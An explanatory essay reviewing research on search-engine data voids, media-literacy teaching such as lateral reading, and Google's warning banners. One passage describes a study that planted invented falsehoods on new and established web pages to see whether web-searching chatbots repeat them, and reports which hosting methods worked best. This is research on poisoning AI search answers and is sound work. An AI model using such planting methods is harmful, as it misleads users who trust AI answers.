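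A chatbot's answer can still reflect the slant of the question. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers that an early version of ChatGPT gave to slanted prompts. People who saw answers to opposite prompts ended up with views about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted phrases online, which none of these studies did, and cited Tripodi's work on how people come to search for such phrases. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, including a new term, "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and a claim that small aircraft are always red. They published one web page about each, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions containing the planted words. The planted page turned up in 31% of cases, and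 the chatbots nearly always repeated its content and linked to it. Only 26.8% of the content that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning. Asking in a skeptical tone helped only slightly.

Where the page was hosted mattered more. Guerra and colleagues put 20 pages on an established website and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. They put the other 15 on new sites and left search engines to find them. The first two groups had a combined success rate of 42.3% and accounted for practically all the successes. This supports Tripodi's point that publishing a page is not enough, although submitting it by hand takes far less effort than the radio and television network she describes. The test was also easy for the attacker, because almost nobody else had written about the subjects. Guerra and colleagues did not measure whether readers believed the answers or how high the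 same pages ranked in an ordinary search, so their results cannot show that AI is worse than Google.

AI tools draw on somewhat weaker sources than ordinary search results do on real political subjects. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with its AI summaries and its Gemini chatbot. For questions about members of Congress and the candidates they defeated, sites with questionable credibility ratings made up 10.6% of the sources in ordinary results, 11.4% in the summaries and 15% in Gemini. About half of all sources had no rating. A poor source does not always produce a poor answer, because a chatbot can cite a page and reject its claim.

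The summaries often sounded confident, as Tripodi feared. On debate questions, a third of them opened with a yes or a no. They were also more sensitive to wording than ordinary search. Edits that didn't change the meaning, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", reduced the overlap in sources by 29%, about twice as much as in ordinary search.

Google seems to show fewer AI summaries where data voids are most likely. Grossman and colleagues found them on only 4.8% of searches that had started trending in the previous five days. One summary named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place, and its sources included a post from a satirical sports account. Rutherford said Google had avoided summaries in data voids to avoid blame for mistakes, but he thinks they could help most there. His comparison with Perplexity supports his view, though the planted pages show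 why Google might hesitate.

Publishers that block AI companies can create new gaps in the sources available for AI answers. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, because those publishers block the program Google uses to collect material for Gemini. Gemini can therefore lack good sources even on a subject that reputable journalists have covered thoroughly.

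## What Tripodi would change in teaching, libraries and search engines

Aslett and colleagues found that searching can raise belief in false stories, but Tripodi does not tell people to stop. According to CSMaP, she told the May 2024 panel that "doing your own research" can also be a force for good. She wants schools and libraries to teach people to search differently, and she wants earlier warning when somebody starts filling a data void.

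### Leaving the page

Teachers and librarians have long given people checklists for judging whether a website is current, relevant and accurate, and whether its author has any authority. Tripodi, Stevenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Libraries Combating Disinformation* that these lists don't suit the web. They cite Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, who traced the lists to librarians choosing materials on a limited budget.

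A checklist keeps people on the page they are judging, studying its design, grammar, domain name and "about" section. Researchers call this vertical reading. Its weakness is that the site's owner controls everything the reader looks at. Anyone can buy a .org address, for example. On a podcast from CITAP, the UNC research center where Tripodi works, the communication researcher Eszter Hargittai recalled that searches for Martin Luther King Jr. used to bring up martinlutherking.org, which a white supremacist organization sponsored.

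Lateral reading means leaving a page quickly to find out what others say about whoever is behind it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the habit after watching ten historians, twenty-five Stanford undergraduates and ten professional fact-checkers judge live websites on subjects such as bullying and teacher tenure. The participants said what they were thinking as they searched. The fact-checkers opened new tabs almost at once, while the historians and students often stayed on the page and read. The fact-checkers were faster and more accurate on every task. Historians read documents closely for a living, so their results suggest that the Virginia voters who relied on close reading to catch journalists lying were using an unreliable method. But fact-checkers check websites every day, so their success doesn't prove that a few lessons would help anyone else.

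Later trials with students suggest that lessons do help. Tripodi and her co-authors list courses lasting from one day to eight lessons, in middle schools, high schools and universities, as well as programs across an urban school district and in Canada. In most of them, significantly more students could use the fact-checkers' methods afterwards. Students had plenty of room to improve. When other researchers gave 3,446 American high school students a live internet connection, most failed to discover that a site denying humans' role in global warming had ties to the fossil fuel industry. The trials mostly tested a skill on set tasks, so they are weaker evidence of what students do at home, when they like a story and nobody has asked them to check it.

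*3 Habits Students Can Develop to Find Credible Online Resources* (Yell, 2026) shows how teachers can put this into practice. Students search for a site's name followed by "fact check" or "credibility check". Wikipedia is a good place to begin. They also practice "click restraint", which means reading down the list of results before choosing one, unlike Phoebe, the Virginia voter who simply read the top few.

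### Looking at your own words

Tripodi's own lesson is about how people decide what to type into a search engine, a step that comes before lateral reading, which begins once they have a page open.

Tripodi and Moeller describe how Tripodi teaches children that the wording of a search affects its results. She searches for "dogs are the best" and then "cats are the best", and Google returns good points in favor of each. The children can see that Google is matching their words, not deciding which animal is better. For adults, she searches for why the sky is blue, which brings up NASA, and then for "why the sky is not blue", which brings up a song of that name and studies explaining that it isn't really blue. She chose nonpolitical examples partly because some librarians could lose their funding or their jobs if they seemed to take sides.

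In UNC-Chapel Hill's *How to improve your media literacy skills*, Tripodi suggests trying keywords outside your usual way of thinking. She says there are few resources for teaching people about them.

The lesson is easy to understand, but Tripodi describes no trial of it. The closest evidence comes from Leung and Urminsky, who found that asking people to search a second time did not help, though showing them broader results did change their beliefs. A second phrase is most useful when both sides have published material in their own terms, as with "NFL ratings up" and "NFL ratings down". In a data void, there may be no second phrase that leads to better results.

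### Whether lateral reading escapes the trap

Lateral reading is a form of doing your own research on Google, so it could lead people to the same planted results. They are protected mainly by searching for the publisher's name instead of copying the publisher's words from a headline, because outsiders have often had reason to write about who the publisher is. A propagandist can coin a new phrase in a minute, but building a good reputation and keeping critics from writing about the organization takes much longer.

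This protection fails when the source is new or obscure. Its name is then a data void too, which the owner can fill with praise. Owners of friendly sites can also vouch for one another's sites, which is the last step in the playbook Tripodi describes.

Many of Tripodi's examples don't start with a website. People who heard Devin Nunes mention Nellie Ohr, for example, had only a name to look up. Lateral reading could help them only after they had searched for her name, when it could show them who ran the conservative sites that filled the top of the results.

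Even the lessons sometimes blur the difference between checking a source and checking a claim. One video that Tripodi and colleagues helped develop encourages viewers to open a new tab and search for "the source or claim". If a new story is built around a planted phrase, searching for the claim could lead viewers to the planted pages unless they use their own words.

Lateral reading also depends on trusting outside sources. If one of the Virginia voters opens a new tab and reads in a newspaper that a favorite site belongs to a lobbying group, the voter may decide that the newspaper is smearing the site. Knowing who is speaking is a good reason for more or less caution, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because lobbyists are sometimes right.

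### Fifteen library patrons in Montana

Most of the trials took place in schools. In November 2021, Tripodi and her colleagues went to Montana to see how adults search. They interviewed six librarians from an urban, a rural and a tribal library, and two university extension educators, who teach the public away from the main campus. They also observed patrons at two of the libraries for about six hours a day and gave fifteen patrons search tasks.

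In the main task, patrons imagined they were researching the minimum wage before an election. The researchers showed them a website from the Employment Policies Institute and asked whether it was reliable. The institute wants a lower minimum wage, and its staff work for a public affairs firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Patrons could open other tabs, but most stayed on the site. One patron was disheartened that the "about" page listed only one person, but gave the institute credit for printing a phone number and citing a book. Even patrons who wanted a higher minimum wage often judged the site credible, so disagreeing with its message didn't make them look into who had written it.

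Domain names misled people too. One patron trusted a student's paper over Wikipedia because the paper was on a college's .edu site. Another deeply distrusted the government but took a .gov address as a sign of reliable information. Patrons without internet at home searched in much the same way as those with it.

When there was time afterwards, the researchers showed patrons a video that teaches lateral reading. It describes a woman whom strangers online called "human garbage" for suing her young nephew over a hug that injured her. The family bore no ill will, and the lawsuit was a formality to get a relative's home insurance to pay her medical bills. Patrons liked the term "lateral reading" but insisted they already did it, although they had just shown that they didn't. One patron who had relied on the institute's "about" page said, "They were already strategies that I tend to use anyway."

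The study's most useful finding is that the people in Montana described their own checking wrongly. This weakens Tripodi's earlier work in Virginia, where she relied heavily on what people told her about how they checked the news. It also makes teaching harder, since people who think they already have a skill are unlikely to sign up for a class in it.

Fifteen people is a very small sample, and Tripodi and colleagues don't give exact counts for each behavior. Being handed a page and asked about it may also have encouraged patrons to read it like homework. The researchers considered this possibility, but patrons who wanted more time said they would use it to read more of the same site.

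### Teaching the method and leaving the claim alone

The librarians thought people needed these lessons but were afraid of starting arguments. One said that if he asked why a patron was searching a certain way, he could end up "knee deep in the mud of ideology", with somebody screaming. The head of the rural library avoided medical and legal subjects in case patrons took her words as advice. Patrons also rarely ask for this kind of help. One librarian joked that nobody comes in to ask where to buy apple-flavored ivermectin, the anti-parasite drug some people took for Covid. Several librarians felt their own training was out of date.

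Tripodi and colleagues therefore propose that librarians teach people how to check a source without taking sides on the claim. A librarian can show someone how to open a new tab without giving an opinion on ivermectin, and the lesson will still be useful for the next rumor. They also suggest using examples from local life, such as a patron with an organic chicken farm who already compared feed suppliers online and never bought from the first one.

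With National Science Foundation funding, the team and its partners built a set of teaching tools. The Digital Inquiry Group, which publishes lateral reading lessons, offers them under the name Search Lit. They include the video and a poster. A 45-minute course teaches lateral reading on phones, where switching tabs is awkward. In Caulfield's game *Bad Influence*, players compete for a job vetting stories for a social media influencer and lose points when they get one wrong. Tripodi and colleagues report what people thought of the video, but not whether anyone searched better after using the tools.

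Their approach should keep librarians out of most arguments, but probably not all. A patron will eventually ask whether to believe Wikipedia or Fox News about a source, and the librarian will have to answer.

In *Moving Beyond Willpower*, Goodsett (2026) agrees that lateral reading can work but thinks it asks too much of individuals. People have to find the willpower to check a story in the moment, against their own habits, the pull of algorithms and their attachment to the creators they follow. Goodsett would rather have librarians help students redesign their information environments so that they see better material in the first place.

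That should take less daily effort, but people still have to choose the new sources, and they may choose badly. Goodsett cites a survey in which 80% of teenagers thought journalists were no more impartial than other online content creators. Many of the Virginia voters Tripodi studied had already chosen their news carefully. They might well have said that they had already redesigned their information environment when they stopped trusting CNN.

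### A dashboard for data voids

Tripodi thinks data voids will always exist, and that the harm comes from the garbage people fill them with. In her 2024 talk, she described a plan to catch this early. At the Search Prompt Integrity and Learning Lab, she and other scholars were studying the tags that mark vandalism and contested phrases on Wikipedia. A sudden run of tags around a term might show that people had begun fighting over it. She wanted to build a dashboard that would show these signals to librarians, journalists and technologists, so that someone could publish good material before most people started searching for the term.

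The dashboard does not appear to have launched by December 2026. Tripodi did not mention it in UNC-Chapel Hill's *SILS researcher rethinks AI responsibility* (2025), an interview about her work on AI and search.

Wikipedia may also be a poor place to spot the most obscure phrases. A subject needs independent coverage to have its own article, and a data void is a subject that hardly anyone has covered. Someone as little known as Nellie Ohr would probably have had no page to vandalize. The tags could still catch a new phrase when people insert it into existing articles.

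Other researchers have tried related approaches. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) mapped the life cycle of data voids across Google and Wikipedia. Researchers for the German Marshall Fund's *The Role of Search Engines in Contesting or Reinforcing Election Fraud Narratives* followed a fixed list of election searches, such as "ballot drop box tampering", and planned to add new terms as stories emerged.

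In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tracked search results for Tripodi's own example, Nellie Ohr. They searched for her name with a series of past end dates to estimate what people would have seen at the time, then used ChatGPT to sort the pages into those spreading the conspiracy theory, those countering it and those that were irrelevant. Each page scored 1 divided by its rank, so first place counted as 1 and tenth as 0.1, and the researchers added up the scores for each side. Pages supporting the theory filled the results first. Opposing pages then climbed, and each side had the higher total at different times until the results settled after about two years. This supports Tripodi's account of the case, though a search with a past end date only approximates what people saw.

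They also simulated contests between the two sides, using Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for the web. In the early stages of a void, publishing the most influential pages first beat choosing pages at random 95% of the time. This is a good argument for early warning, but their method requires somebody to know already which phrase to watch. Tripodi's dashboard is supposed to supply that information.

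A public dashboard could also spread the phrases it lists. Tripodi acknowledged on the CITAP podcast that reporters may amplify a conspiracy theory by covering it, but that ignoring it leaves the search results to its supporters. Her colleague Will Partin, who had worked on threats to the 2020 census, described publishing alternative material quietly and warning technology companies in private meetings. An alert system with limited access might be safer than a public one, which the people planting the phrases could also read.

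### What Google has built and dropped

Google has put a version of lateral reading into its search results. A menu beside most results opens a panel, "About This Result", that describes the site, using Wikipedia where it can. A further link, "More About This Page", shows what others on the web have written about the site. This page is the most useful part for lateral reading, but people in the European Union viewed it only about 43 million times in the second half of 2025, compared with about 639 million views of the panel's source section, according to Google's *Report March 2026* (2026). Where Wikipedia has no description of a site, Google shows an AI summary, so readers depend on AI most for little-known sites.

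Google also runs a course for librarians and teachers, who then teach others. The course uses Caulfield's SIFT method: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Google trained sixteen people in Europe in those six months.

At the same time, Google has stopped using fact-checkers' work to label search results. Full Fact complains in *The web just got a little harder to trust* that fact-checkers got no warning. A Google spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that the change was a "minor cleanup" affecting very few results.

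The closest thing to Tripodi's dashboard was a set of warning banners above Google's search results. Google introduced one for searches with no good match, one for fast-changing news and, in August 2022, one for searches where its systems had low confidence in the overall quality of the results. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, measured how often the banners appeared. They collected links from social media that opened a search on Google or another search engine with the query already filled in. From these they extracted 1.4 million different queries, which they ran on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

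About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always about poor matches. The low-quality warning appeared on 301 queries (0.021%) in the first round, fewer in the second, and none in the third.

The warning also appeared inconsistently. When Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 queries 73 times, a few hours apart, 40 always produced it, 166 never did, 90 sometimes did and five returned no results. *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams, 2025) shows two searches, made hours apart, for "vril lizard", a mythical creature that supposedly controls politicians' minds. Only one carried the warning.

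Better results don't explain why the warning vanished, since the average quality of the sources rose by only about 1% over the study and many queries that had once triggered the warning still returned poor sites. Williams writes that Google made no announcement and that the researchers don't know the reason. In its March 2026 report, Google gives figures only for the other two banners and mentions exploring new ways to inform people through its AI features. Tripodi worries about AI answers, so she would presumably want a warning on them at least as much as on ordinary search results.

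Using ratings of websites, Robertson and colleagues counted a page of results as low-quality if its sources averaged 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. By this standard, between 0.63% and 0.83% of the queries led to low-quality results, and Google had put its warning on fewer than one in 200 of those pages. The low percentages suggest that a stranger's invitation to search for something usually doesn't lead to low-quality results. But some of the links dated back to 2006, so a void that existed when someone posted a link could have filled with better material by the time the researchers looked.

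### Where Google and Tripodi disagree

Tripodi said in 2024 that Google had repeatedly told her that her writing was inaccurate, but that an accidental leak of information about its algorithms had since convinced her she was "pretty accurate". She did not say which statements Google disputed or what in the leak supported them, so it is hard to judge who was right.

Tripodi and Clement Wolf, who works on information policy at Google, disagree about what the company owes its users. On the CITAP podcast, Wolf told her that Google favors authoritative pages after sudden events, sometimes over newer ones. He said the terms used by niche communities are harder to handle. But he argued that Google should show people material it considers untrustworthy if they really want to see it. Google's *Report September 2025* (2025) lists respect for user choice among the company's guiding principles.

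This is reasonable when people know what they are choosing, but sometimes they may not. Robertson and colleagues describe a shared link to a search for "covid vaccine detox" that included a command limiting the results to Natural News, a site with a quality score of zero. A person who clicked on the link might think they were seeing results from the whole web. None of the searches with such commands triggered the low-quality warning.

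Respect for choice is also a weak reason for dropping the warning, because people could still see all the results when it appeared. Google vice president Pandu Nayak stressed this when the company launched the warning, as Telangana Today's *Google expands AI-based content advisories to more searches* (2022) reported.

Tripodi's demands of technology companies are vague. In the 2025 interview, she said they should develop AI with "integrity and caution" and that the United States needs real legislation on data privacy. She has criticized the role of money in search but hasn't proposed another way to fund search engines. She doesn't explain what Google should do when it detects a planted phrase, or who should decide that a phrase is planted. If Google put a warning above mostly conservative pages, the people who believed Twitter was blocking #1984 could see it as proof of censorship.

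Robertson and colleagues ask Google to disclose when its warnings appear and what effect they have. Outsiders could then check whether searches typical of the left and the right get warnings equally often when their results are equally poor.
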